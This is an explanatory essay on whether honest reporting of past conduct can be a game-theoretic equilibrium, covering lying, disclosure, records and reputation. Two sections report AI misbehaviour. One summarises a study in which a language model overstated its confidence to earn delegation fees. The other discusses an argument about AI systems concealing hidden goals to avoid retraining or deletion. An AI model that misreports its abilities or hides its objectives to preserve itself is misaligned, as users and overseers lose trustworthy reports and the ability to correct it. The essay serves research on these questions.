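# Whether honesty can be an equilibrium when agents may misrepresent their memories

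## Memories, reports and what counts as an equilibrium

People, firms and other agents often depend on one another's accounts of the past. Suppose a contractor bids for a kitchen job, and the client asks how her earlier jobs went. Of the six, four went well, one ran two months late, and the roof leaked on another. Only the contractor remembers all this. She may lose the job if she gives a faithful account, and if she leaves out the leak, the client has no direct way to tell. Game theorists treat this kind of situation as a game, in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose, and they call a stable pattern of choices an equilibrium. Asking whether honesty can be an equilibrium means asking whether agents who care only about their own payoffs would tell the truth about their past and also behave as they claim.

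### From the event to the report

Four things can differ in the contractor's story: what happened on the job, what her memory stored, what she can recall when the client asks, and what she then reports. Errors can occur in storage and recall without any wish to mislead. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, goes through the psychologist Daniel Schacter's catalogue of ordinary memory failures. Absent-mindedness is a lapse while a person takes something in or tries to retrieve it. Transience is loss with delay. Blocking is a temporary failure to retrieve something the person would still recognise, and misattribution ties a real detail to the wrong source. So the contractor may never have noticed the leak, may have noticed it and since forgotten it, or may remember it well but place it on a rival's job.

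The last step differs because she controls it. *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism* describes a framework by Koriat and Goldsmith in which a witness, asked the colour of a man's hat, first retrieves a detailed answer ("navy blue"), then judges how sure she is of it. If her confidence passes some threshold, she gives that answer. Otherwise she looks for a coarser one ("dark"). She therefore partly decides how much detail to trade for accuracy, so a vague or missing answer is weak evidence that she has forgotten. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* that a person who fails to report even a traumatic event may still be able to remember it.

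Psychologists usually sort memory errors into omissions and commissions. For accounts of past conduct, it helps to divide commissions into alterations and fabrications. The contractor omits if she leaves out the leak, alters if she says the late job finished on time, and fabricates if she describes a seventh job that never took place. She could make any of these errors deliberately or innocently. In one family of experiments that Otgaar and colleagues review, researchers interviewed people several times about a childhood event that had never occurred, such as getting lost in a shopping mall, and about 30% came to report it as something they had lived through. In another experiment, children removed three pieces of clothing from a puppet and then heard that they had removed only two. A significant minority later reported two. Otgaar and colleagues allow that omissions like these may be failures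 to report something the person still remembers, so it is hard to tell lost memory from withheld memory even in a laboratory, where researchers know exactly what happened.

### Lies, honest reports and deception

To tell whether a false report is a lie, then, one has to compare it with what the speaker believes. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, bases his definitions on this comparison. He assumes that each message has an accepted meaning of the form "the true state is on this list". A message is a lie if the list leaves out the state the speaker believes to be true, and true if the list includes it. It is the whole truth if the list contains only that state. For the contractor, who remembers two bad jobs out of six, "none went wrong" is a lie, "no more than three went wrong" is true, and "exactly two went wrong" is the whole truth. If she has forgotten a third bad job, "exactly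 two went wrong" is false but not a lie.

An honest report in this sense matches what the agent remembers, so it can be false when the memory is wrong. Sobel concedes that this may be a limitation for anyone enforcing a law against lying, who would want an objective standard. But it is the right definition for a question about incentives, since an agent can only choose whether to report what it remembers. Sobel also distinguishes an honest strategy, which never produces a lie, from a completely honest one, which always produces the whole truth. A contractor who lists only her four good jobs, without claiming that the list is complete, is honest but not completely honest. A client who wants to know how *all* the jobs went needs her to be completely honest.

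Some philosophers would add that a liar must intend to deceive. Sobel leaves intention out and cites a study by Coleman and Kay in support. Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features (the statement is false, the speaker thinks it false, the speaker means to deceive) and asked people which contained lies. All three features affected the answers, but the four stories people most often called lies were those in which the speaker thought the statement false.

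Deception is a separate matter, because it depends on what the listener makes of the message. In Sobel's definition a message *m* is deceptive if the speaker could have sent some other message *n* that would have left the listener closer to the truth. Formally, the beliefs that follow *m* are a mixture of the beliefs that follow *n* and beliefs that rule out the true state altogether:

μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ, with 0 ≤ *p* < 1,

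where μ(· | *m*) is the listener's belief after hearing *m*, ρ gives the true state no weight, and μ(· | *n*) gives it at least some.

Suppose half of all contractors had a leak on their last job. Those without a leak all say "it went fine", and so do two in three of those with one. The rest admit the leak. A client who knows these habits and hears "it went fine" will put the chance of a leak at (½ × ⅔) / (½ × ⅔ + ½) = 40%. His estimate is accurate, since 40% of the contractors who say this did have a leak. But a contractor who had a leak and said "it went fine" has still deceived him, because by admitting it she could have moved him from 40% to certainty. (Here *p* is 0.4 and ρ is the belief that there was no leak.) Sobel points out that a pattern like this can be an equilibrium for suitable preferences, so even a listener who reasons perfectly can be deceived.

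Lying and deceiving can also occur separately. If every seller exaggerates by the same amount and every buyer discounts the claims accordingly, the sellers lie but deceive nobody. A contractor who hands over the paperwork for her good jobs and withholds the rest may deceive without saying anything false.

### The game played once

Whether any of this is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. Suppose the contractor can do the kitchen properly or cut corners in places that won't show for a year, and the client can pay the last instalment or find a pretext to keep it. Each decides without knowing what the other will do. The decent choice is cooperating, and the other is defecting. The payoffs are as follows, with the contractor's first in each pair.

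| | Client cooperates | Client defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Contractor cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Contractor defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. If the client cooperates, the contractor gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. The client faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

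Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition than dominance. It is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because no driver gains by switching to the left alone. But driving on the right is not a dominant strategy, because it is worse than driving on the left when everyone else drives on the left. In the table, mutual defection is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because an agent that switches alone rises from 3 to 5.

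When the same agents expect to play again, or when new partners learn how they played before, defecting today can lower an agent's later payoffs. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to next period's payoff relative to this one's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period counts as 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 the period after that counts as 2.43. If δ is high enough, getting 3 every period can be worth more than getting 5 once and then 1 in each later period.

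*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) separates two things that can lower δ, impatience and the chance of leaving the game. A contractor who has a 95% chance of staying in business each year, and who values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today, has δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Her expected time in business is 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 years, regardless of her impatience. In most earlier models of reputation only the product matters, but Pei argues that the two parts have different effects once an agent can edit the record of its own past.

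### What the client can check

The contractor knows about the leak and the client does not, so her knowledge is private information. How she can use it depends on the kind of claim she can make. "My clients were all happy" is cheap talk, a claim she can make freely and nobody can check. A signed inspection certificate is hard evidence, which she can withhold but cannot forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* uses this distinction to divide most theoretical work on direct communication into two branches. In the first, which starts from papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, agents can withhold information but cannot lie. In the second, which goes back to Crawford and Sobel in 1982, speakers can say anything.

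Sobel shows that any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game remains an equilibrium if the words swap meanings. Suppose contractors with good histories all started saying "dreadful", those with bad histories said "spotless", and clients adjusted. Everyone would do exactly as well as before, although every contractor would now be lying. Honest talk therefore requires people to use words in the accepted way, as well as good incentives.

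The conflict of interest is a harder obstacle. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker always wants a higher response than the listener would choose if he knew the facts, as when a contractor wants a client to trust her somewhat more than her history warrants. No equilibrium of the model has the speaker always telling the whole truth, but every equilibrium outcome can be reached with statements that are true but vague, such as "between one and three jobs went wrong".

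Often the client sees a record, such as a page of reviews or a list of past jobs, instead of hearing a story. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, models a record as a sequence of signals about an agent's past actions and defines two ways to tamper with it. Take a contractor who cooperated, defected and then cooperated again, and suppose for simplicity that the signals correctly show C, D, C. If she can erase, she can show any selection of the signals in their original order, so she can show C, C but not C, C, C. If she can add, she can insert any signals she likes but must keep all the true ones, so she can surround the D with invented Cs but can't remove it. Changing the D into a C would require both powers. Either power can greatly damage cooperation among long-lived agents, though the result for adding requires noisy signals.

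### Honest and opportunistic types

Clients ask about the past because they want to predict what the contractor will do next, and the usual way to model this is to suppose that agents come in types. In Pei's reputation model, a long-lived seller is either honest or opportunistic. The honest type takes a fixed "commitment action" in every period and never erases anything from its record. The opportunistic type chooses its actions and erasures to maximize its payoff. Buyers cannot see the seller's type, so they start with some probability that the seller is honest and revise it when they see the record. This revised probability is the seller's reputation. With the payoffs above, the natural commitment action is to cooperate: an honest contractor does the kitchen properly even when cutting corners would bring her 5 instead of 3. In the models, value-consistent behaviour means following the rule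 one professes even when breaking it would give a higher immediate payoff.

A looser version lets the agent choose its promises. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), the honest type chooses what to announce each period, then does it whenever possible. A contractor who says she can only manage a basic job this month, and then does a basic job, has kept her word by this standard, whereas Pei's honest seller would have had to do the full job regardless. Promises can also turn out to be impossible to keep, for example because of technical difficulties. Clients see only whether the contractor kept her word, so a broken promise is ambiguous evidence about her type, much as a false report is ambiguous evidence of a lie.

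All these models assume an honest type. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) explicitly takes the share of honest agents as given, and places them in a tradition of "commitment types" that goes back to David Kreps and his co-authors. Because these agents cannot cheat, their behavior does not show that honesty is to an agent's advantage. That depends on whether an opportunistic agent does best by acting and reporting as an honest one would.

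In a single round, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, but only for a discouraging reason. Suppose the contractor tells the client about her last job before they play the game in the table once. Defection is the client's dominant strategy, so he defects whatever he hears. The contractor then gets 1 whatever she says, so honesty is a best response only because the client doesn't act on her report. She also defects, which means she honestly reports bad work and then does more of it. If the client instead cooperated after a good report and defected after a bad one, a contractor who had botched her last job could claim it went well, defect again and get 5, while the truth would get her 1. Once the game repeats and clients do act on reports, is honesty still a best response for an agent who would gain from a false report? And is it a best response to behave in the way that agent would like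 to be able to report?

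## Why honesty pays when the record is true

Suppose the client is a landlord with many flats who can hire the same contractor for a new kitchen every period, and after each job both learn exactly what the other did. The contractor can't gain by misdescribing an earlier job, because the landlord already knows how it went. She can only appear to do decent work by actually doing it. Whether that is worthwhile for her depends on how much she cares about later jobs.

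### How much patience it takes

Let both follow a simple rule: cooperate on the first job, keep cooperating as long as neither has ever defected, and defect forever after any defection. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. If both follow it, the contractor gets 3 every period, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If she cuts corners once, she gets 5 today. The landlord never trusts her again, so the best she can do from then on is to defect as well and get 1 per period. That is worth

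5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Doing the job properly is at least as good when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what she gains today by cheating. The denominator is the drop from her payoff on the day she cheats to her payoff on each later day. A bigger temptation raises the threshold. If cheating paid 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 6/8, or 0.75. With the original payoffs and δ = 0.9, honest work is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

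The threat also has to be believable. Once someone has defected, each agent expects the other to keep defecting, and an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1 without changing how the other plays later. So neither wants to abandon the punishment alone. But both would prefer to forget the breach together and return to 3 each, and if the contractor expects to persuade the landlord to do this, the threat is a much weaker deterrent.

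The same logic applies to what she says about her past. Suppose she works for a new client each period, and every client can read a complete and accurate register of her jobs. Then she gains nothing by lying. If clients ignore the lie, she is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If they treat a report that contradicts the register as a breach, a contractor in good standing who lies loses 2 in every later period, so she does strictly better by telling the truth.

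### An equilibrium, not a dominant strategy

Honesty is not a dominant strategy, though people who make this argument sometimes conclude that it is. The next table gives the contractor's average payoff per period at δ = 0.9, with each total multiplied by (1 − δ) so that a steady payoff of 3 counts as 3.

| | Landlord follows grim trigger | Landlord always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Contractor follows grim trigger** | 3 | 0.9 |
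| **Contractor always defects** | 1.4 | 1 |

Against a landlord who always defects, a contractor who starts by cooperating gets 0 on the first job and 1 on each later job, for an average of 0.9. Defecting from the start would get her 1. More patience narrows the gap (at δ = 0.99 she averages 0.99) but never closes it. Conditional cooperation is therefore a best response to a partner who also cooperates conditionally, but not to one who never cooperates. Whether she should start by cooperating depends on how likely she is to meet each kind.

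The table also shows that universal defection, the equilibrium of the single round, is still an equilibrium when the game repeats. Another equilibrium at δ = 0.9 is for both agents to cooperate on odd-numbered jobs and defect on even-numbered ones, with permanent defection as the penalty for any departure. This gives each of them about 2.05 per period. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than it could guarantee itself alone (here 1). A true record therefore makes honest dealing possible, but other outcomes remain possible too.

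*The evolution of cooperation* (1981), the best-known defence of reciprocity, combined a model of repeated pairwise encounters with a computer tournament. It concluded that reciprocity can get started in an asocial world, do well against a wide range of strategies and resist invasion once established. Resisting invasion is a property of an equilibrium, but reciprocity need not be the only strategy that has it, because an established population of defectors can also resist a lone cooperator.

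### When both know which job is the last

Now suppose the landlord has exactly ten flats, and both know it. Nothing they do on the tenth job can affect a later one, so both defect, as they would in the game played once. Both foresee this on the ninth job, and since good behaviour then cannot secure cooperation on the tenth, they defect on the ninth as well, then on the eighth, and so on back to the first. The record is still true, but neither has any use for it. Patience doesn't help either, since the same reasoning holds even at δ = 1.

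The unravelling happens only if both parties know when the last job will be. If there is always some chance of another job, the earlier argument applies, with δ now including that chance. For a contractor whose impatience alone would put δ at 0.9, a chance of 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, is enough to bring δ to the required 0.5.

Doubt about the other player's type can also help sustain honesty. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) describe a line of reputation models, beginning in 1982, that shows how such doubt can lead an opportunist to imitate a better type. Their own two-period model also includes this doubt, but they prove that truthful reporting fails in both periods, although one might expect the opportunist to lie only in the second.

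### A failure that looks like bad luck

In the model of Arghal and colleagues, a user decides in each period whether to hand a task to an AI agent for a fee or do it herself at greater cost. Only the agent knows whether its chance of success on the task is high or low, and it reports one or the other. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. An abler agent more often gets tasks it is likely to complete. For example, if a completed task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself costs 4 and the fee is 1, she gains from delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 70%.

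In the last period, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it always reports high if the user delegates only after a high report.

Honesty fails in the first period for a different reason. Suppose the user believed that even strategic agents told the truth. She would then take a high report as proof that the agent could probably do the task, and if it failed, she would blame bad luck. So an agent that expected to fail could claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. Because the user's belief makes lying safe, it can't be part of an equilibrium. Truthful reporting can be an equilibrium only when the report doesn't affect what the agent earns, as in the single-round game.

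Patience doesn't make the agent honest here, though it did in the kitchen trade. If the user might stop trusting the agent after one failure, a sufficiently patient agent bluffs on some of its hard tasks rather than all of them. Beyond that point, extra patience changes only how often the user forgives a failure, not how often the agent bluffs. The agent bluffs more when the user thinks it is more honest. These results cover two periods and a restricted class of equilibria, though Arghal and colleagues argue that the second period can represent the rest of a longer game.

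The user's record is true because, if she delegates, she sees without error whether the task succeeded. But she doesn't see what the agent believed when it made its report, and whether the report was a lie depends on that belief. The landlord had better evidence because he learned the contractor's *action*. The repeated-game argument supports honest reporting only if the record reveals lies, and an accurate list of outcomes may not reveal them.

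Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true chance that it would succeed at each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In states where the only equilibrium is to bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the researchers simply asked it, and the incentives of the game doubled the gap. The researchers estimate that a user who took the reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation. A more sceptical user could not recover most of that loss,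 because the reports no longer contain the information needed.

### Punishment by strangers

A landlord who keeps hiring the same contractor can punish her himself for a breach. In a large society, the victim may never meet the culprit again, so someone else has to do the punishing. Kandori (1992) proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sustain cooperation even when agents know only their own experience. He also proved that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with its conduct.

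The first result is the more surprising, and it works by contagion, which *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains. In every period, agents meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma. They see what their own partners do but never learn who those partners are. Each agent cooperates until either player defects in one of her matches, and then defects forever. If the contractor cheats a plasterer, the plasterer cheats his next partner, who cheats the one after, and eventually the contractor meets partners who cheat her. If she is patient enough, this prospect deters her from cheating.

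The weak point is the plasterer's incentive to punish. He has just met what may be the only defector in town, and if he goes on cooperating, he can slow the collapse of a system he benefits from. He will punish only if cooperating with a defector would hurt him badly enough. Kandori's argument therefore requires that loss to be large, and Pei notes that it must become implausibly large as the population grows. In the payoffs used here, the loss is only 1, the difference between getting 1 and getting 0. Another weakness is that one slip ends cooperation for everybody.

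Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the need for a large loss by making the punishment milder. He first lets everyone see a random draw at the end of each period, which sometimes cancels all punishments at once. He sets the chance of cancellation so that, while everyone is still cooperating, an agent is indifferent between cooperating and setting off the contagion. Once the contagion has started, one more defector does less additional harm, so the plasterer gains less by holding back and prefers to punish. Ellison then shows that very patient agents can do without the draw. They split the periods into, say, ten separate games, each played every tenth period. This makes the next round of each game more distant, which has the same effect as lower patience.

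Ellison's equilibria with the random draw also survive mistakes, as long as they are rare and independent of one another. Agents who always defect are harder to deal with. Pei explains that after an amnesty, someone who has met many defections may suspect that the town is full of such agents, and so have no reason to cooperate again.

Contagion also relies on the fact that players in the prisoner's dilemma gain immediately by defecting. A customer who punishes a bad seller by not buying may gain nothing from it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) proves a result that does not need this immediate gain and covers almost any game. It shows that if agents in a finite, anonymous population are patient enough, they can attain the same payoffs as if everyone could see who did what, even without records, cheap talk or public random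 draws.

Their proof is directly relevant to honest reporting because the agents have to tell one another what happened, and can do so only through their actions. To send a "1", an agent plays one action for a long stretch and then a second action for equally long. To send a "0", it reverses the order. Meanwhile, the others mostly play the second action. A listener who tries to alter the message by playing the first action herself will almost certainly garble it instead, and garbled messages lead to punishment for everyone. Once the agents have pooled what they saw, they can work out what any one of them did, because two agents observe every match. Each agent's later payoff is adjusted by a different agent.

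So truthful accounts of the past can be part of an equilibrium without any official record. Deb and colleagues say their construction is much too complicated to describe how people behave. It also requires agents to be more patient as the population grows, with the required discount factor approaching 1. They conclude that in a finite population, institutions such as credit bureaus and online ratings must be useful either because agents are not patient enough to do without them or because records allow simpler and more robust equilibria.

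### Records that nobody can edit

Contagion fails completely with a continuum of agents, a population so large that each agent is a negligible part of it. The contractor's victims, and their victims in turn, never make up a noticeable share of the people she meets, so she never suffers for her breach. She will behave only if new partners know something about her past. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, asked whether it is enough for them to see only her past actions, not those of her earlier partners.

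His answer is yes, provided the record is true. *Micro Theory Reading Group* (Celiktemur, 2011), a set of slides on the result, explicitly assumes that a "history repository" honestly keeps track of everyone's actions and that each agent consults it free of charge. The patience needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. With the payoffs used here, it is 0.5, the same as for the landlord and the contractor.

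The equilibrium is more delicate than grim trigger, however. A new client cooperates with a probability that depends on the contractor's record, and these probabilities make the contractor exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the contractor has a spotless record. If she defects, she gains 2 today, but her next client cooperates with probability 8/9 instead of 1. Once later clients' reactions are included, her average payoff from then on falls by 2/9, which cancels the gain. The client is also indifferent, so he gains nothing by treating her according to her record, and small frictions can break the equilibrium. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that it fails if looking up a partner's past has even an infinitesimal cost. Celiktemur adds that, with payoffs like these, cooperation gradually disappears after a small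 share of the population defects by mistake.

With these payoffs, people can't be given a definite reason to reward good records if each record lists only the agent's own actions. Defecting gains an agent 2 against a partner who cooperates and 1 against a partner who defects. A defection looks the same on the record whether it cheated a decent partner or punished a bad one, so it reduces the agent's later payoffs by the same amount. That reduction can't be both above 2, to deter cheating, and below 1, to make punishing worthwhile. An agent with a strict preference will therefore treat all partners alike, and if partners don't respond to records, no one has a reason to cooperate. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove that whenever defecting gains at least as much against a cooperator as against a defector, universal defection is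 the only strict equilibrium with records of this kind, meaning the only one in which each agent has a single best choice in every situation.

Different payoffs can remove the obstacle. Clark and colleagues work out when long-lived agents with slightly error-prone records of their own actions can reach nearly full cooperation. They consider only strict equilibria in which no two partners are stuck in an outcome both would rather leave. Under their conditions, cooperation would be possible if the payoff from cheating were below 4 instead of 5. If it stayed at 5, the cheated partner's payoff would have to fall from 0 to below −3.

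A slightly richer record is a more general solution. If it also shows what each past partner did to the agent, clients can count a defection against a cooperator as a breach and excuse a defection against a defector. Clark and colleagues prove that such records support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma when lives are long and errors rare. They class eBay's ratings as the poorer kind of record and cite Airbnb as an example of the richer kind, because its users can look up the feedback that their partners left about others. Another remedy is to let clients decline to deal with a contractor. If declining is worse for both than mutual cooperation, refusing a cheat is easy to tell from cheating, so even records of an agent's own actions are enough to support cooperation.

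These theorems show what records can sustain, but people may not use those records. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021, *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*) ran an experiment with real payments in which participants could see their partners' past play. They report that this information may not raise cooperation by itself, and estimate that some participants always defected. That is consistent with the theory, since universal defection remains an equilibrium under every kind of record. Clark and colleagues take the record system as given and leave open how a society would get its members to fill in the records truthfully.

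### The argument applied to AI

Cano, in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, uses the equilibrium argument to propose how developers should treat AI systems that may have hidden goals. He assumes that training a system on human ratings shapes its outputs without determining its internal objective, which may differ from what the developers reward, and that the system acts strategically to preserve that objective. If the system expects honest disclosure to lead to retraining or deletion, it is better off concealing its objective. If developers instead respond with temporary restrictions and further testing, and if concealment leaves the system worse off than disclosure, honesty becomes its best response.

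Cano describes the goal as a state in which cooperation "strictly dominates" deception. His formula requires only that cooperation be worth at least as much as deception, and he then calls the result a Nash equilibrium. These are three different claims, and his argument supports only the last, under suitable payoffs. Cooperation cannot be dominant because, by his own account, a system facing punitive developers does better by concealing.

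Cano's premise that concealment is worse for a system than disclosure needs something like a true record, because a system is penalised for concealing its objective only if the concealment is sometimes detected. Cano doesn't model detection, and he argues that a deceptive system and an aligned one may behave alike under evaluation. The developer would then be like the user who cannot tell a bluff from bad luck. The premises about hidden goals and strategic behaviour don't depend on any record, though Cano concedes that present systems may lack the stable strategic agency he assumes, and he offers the argument mainly for future ones.

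Two further premises also depend on records, though less obviously. The first is that the system expects lenient treatment, which it has little reason to do unless it can see how the developer handled earlier disclosures. The second is that the developer can tell a full disclosure from a selective one. If every admission led to lenient treatment, a system could hide a serious divergence by admitting only to a trivial one.

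## Leaving memories out

An agent that cannot forge memories may still withhold them. Suppose a new client asks the contractor about her last job. An inspector gave it a score between 0 (a disaster) and 1 (flawless), with every score equally likely, and she has his signed certificate. She can show or withhold the certificate, but she can't alter it. The client pays her an amount equal to his best estimate of the score, and the two never deal again, so she has no later income to protect. A contractor with a bad score seems to have a reason to withhold the certificate.

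### How silence unravels

Suppose that at first only contractors who scored above 0.9 show their certificates. The others average 0.45, so the client pays 0.45 to anyone who shows nothing. Everyone who scored above 0.45 would then do better to show their certificate. Once they do, the average among the rest drops to 0.225, so everyone above 0.225 has a reason to show theirs too. The process continues until contractors who show nothing are paid nothing. Smith goes through the same steps with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

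Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box of apples who may say anything true about how many it holds. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well give the exact number.

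*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a proof that skips the intermediate steps. Contractors stay silent only if silence pays at least as much as showing, so the payment for silence must be at least as high as every silent contractor's score. If the client's estimates are right on average, that payment equals the average of the silent contractors' scores. An average can be at least as high as every number in a group only if the numbers are all the same, so the silent contractors all have the same score, and the client knows what it is.

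In Grossman's model, complete honesty is an equilibrium that doesn't depend on patience, reputation or any record of past dealings. Grossman chose a seller with no future customers because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. Buyers need no experience with the seller, since they can work out what silence means from the seller's incentives. On these assumptions, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

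The result is also more definite than the folk theorem, which allows bad outcomes alongside good ones. Milgrom finds another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. But that buyer would be acting against his own interest by ignoring precise evidence. If he has to respond sensibly to any report the salesman could make, including reports he doesn't expect, full disclosure is the only outcome left. Showing everything is still not a dominant strategy, because a contractor who scored 0.3 would keep quiet if the client paid 0.5 for silence.

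### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if showing the certificate is free, the client knows that the contractor has one, and he draws the right conclusion when she doesn't show it.

A small disclosure fee keeps only the lowest scorers silent. Suppose the inspector charges 0.1 to release a certificate. If contractors with scores below some cutoff *c* stay silent, their average score is *c*/2, and a contractor at the cutoff does equally well by paying the fee or staying silent. So *c* − 0.1 = *c*/2, which gives *c* = 0.2. Smith, who traces this version to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, points out that the fees are a pure loss to the contractors who pay them. The average payment to contractors is 0.5 regardless of who shows their scores, so a contractor who didn't yet know her score would rather commit never to show it.

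The client may also be short of time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. In equilibrium the salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen. If the contractor has six certificates and the client will read three, she shows her best three, say 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. He allows for the three she left out by inferring that they lie between 0 and 0.7, and estimates them at 0.35 on average.

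He can do this only because he knows there are six. Milgrom acknowledges that his main model in effect lets the buyer check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the number of items uncertain, but doesn't pursue the idea.

### "I do not remember"

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release forecasts even when doing so would not affect the firm's future earnings. In his model, as Smith presents it, the manager has no information with some probability *p*, and an uninformed manager can't prove that he is uninformed. For the contractor, *p* is the chance that she has lost the certificate and forgotten the score, and it is the same for every score.

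In equilibrium, a contractor with a certificate now shows scores above a cutoff *c* and keeps quiet about scores below it. Complete openness can't be an equilibrium. If every contractor with a certificate showed it, only the forgetful would be silent, and the client would pay them the average, 0.5. A contractor who scored 0.1 would then pretend to have forgotten.

To find the cutoff, work out what the client should pay for silence. A share *p* of contractors have lost their scores, which average ½. A share (1 − *p*)*c* have scores below the cutoff and are hiding them, and those average *c*/2. The client's estimate is therefore

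[*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*)*c* × *c*/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*].

A contractor who scored exactly *c* must be indifferent between showing and silence, so this estimate has to equal *c*. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

*c*² = *p*(1 − *c*)².

Taking square roots gives *c* = √*p* (1 − *c*), and so

*c* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

The share of contractors who stay silent, *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, simplifies to √*p*.

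| Chance that the memory is missing (*p*) | Cutoff (*c*) | Share of contractors who stay silent | Share of the silent who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When a few contractors really forget, many more can plausibly pretend to have forgotten. If one in a hundred has really lost the memory, another nine act as if they had.

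Contractors who have really forgotten lose out. At *p* = 0.1 their scores average 0.5, but the client estimates them at 0.24, and what they lose goes to the contractors who are hiding lower scores. The client's estimate is right on average across the two groups. Smith adds, citing Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, that no pattern of disclosure could make the estimate lower, so a client who was even more suspicious would be making a mistake.

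Under Sobel's definition, a contractor who remembers a bad score and says "I don't remember" has lied, but one who says nothing has not. The difference doesn't affect anyone's payoff in this model. The certificate is hard evidence, but the claim to have lost it is cheap talk that any silent contractor can make. A client who could question the contractor further might learn more.

The same excuse comes in other forms. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose information about quality is sometimes inconclusive. If he learns that the quality is low, he keeps quiet, and buyers allow for the chance that he doesn't know. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a trader can hide poor early returns by claiming a shorter trading record, because investors don't know how long the full record is.

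Outside news can expose the pretence. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest that managers give themselves away if they respond to bad news that investors heard elsewhere by producing information showing that things are not so bad. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the contractor has kept quiet about a score of 0.2, but the client then learns from a neighbour that the score was below 0.3. The range of possible scores is now three-tenths as wide, and the cutoff falls in proportion, from 0.24 to 0.07. The contractor now does better to produce the certificate, but doing so also proves she had it all along.

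Sometimes a contractor who has truly lost the memory can do without it. Grossman also studies facts that are too costly to explain or prove, and finds that sellers offer warranties instead. For example, a lawyer can charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss rather than go through all his old cases. If the contractor promises to repair any leak at her own expense, the client has less need to know about her last roof. This works only if both of them can observe the leak and the client can't cause it.

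### Keeping fewer records

So far we have treated *p* as a fact about memory, but the contractor can partly choose it. She might stop asking for inspections or clear out the drawer every month. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) assumes that people can prove what they learned but not how they learned it, since the process may be long and hard to monitor. Similarly, the contractor can prove a good score but not how many of her jobs she had inspected.

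A contractor who already has a bad score to hide gains when gaps in records are common, because raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the payment for silence from 0.24 to 0.41. This payment depends on how common clients believe the gaps are, so she does best if they think her records are patchy while she secretly keeps everything. She can then show the good scores and blame the missing ones on bad filing. If clients believe *p* is 0.1, a contractor who secretly keeps every certificate averages 0.53, compared with 0.50 for one whose records really are that patchy.

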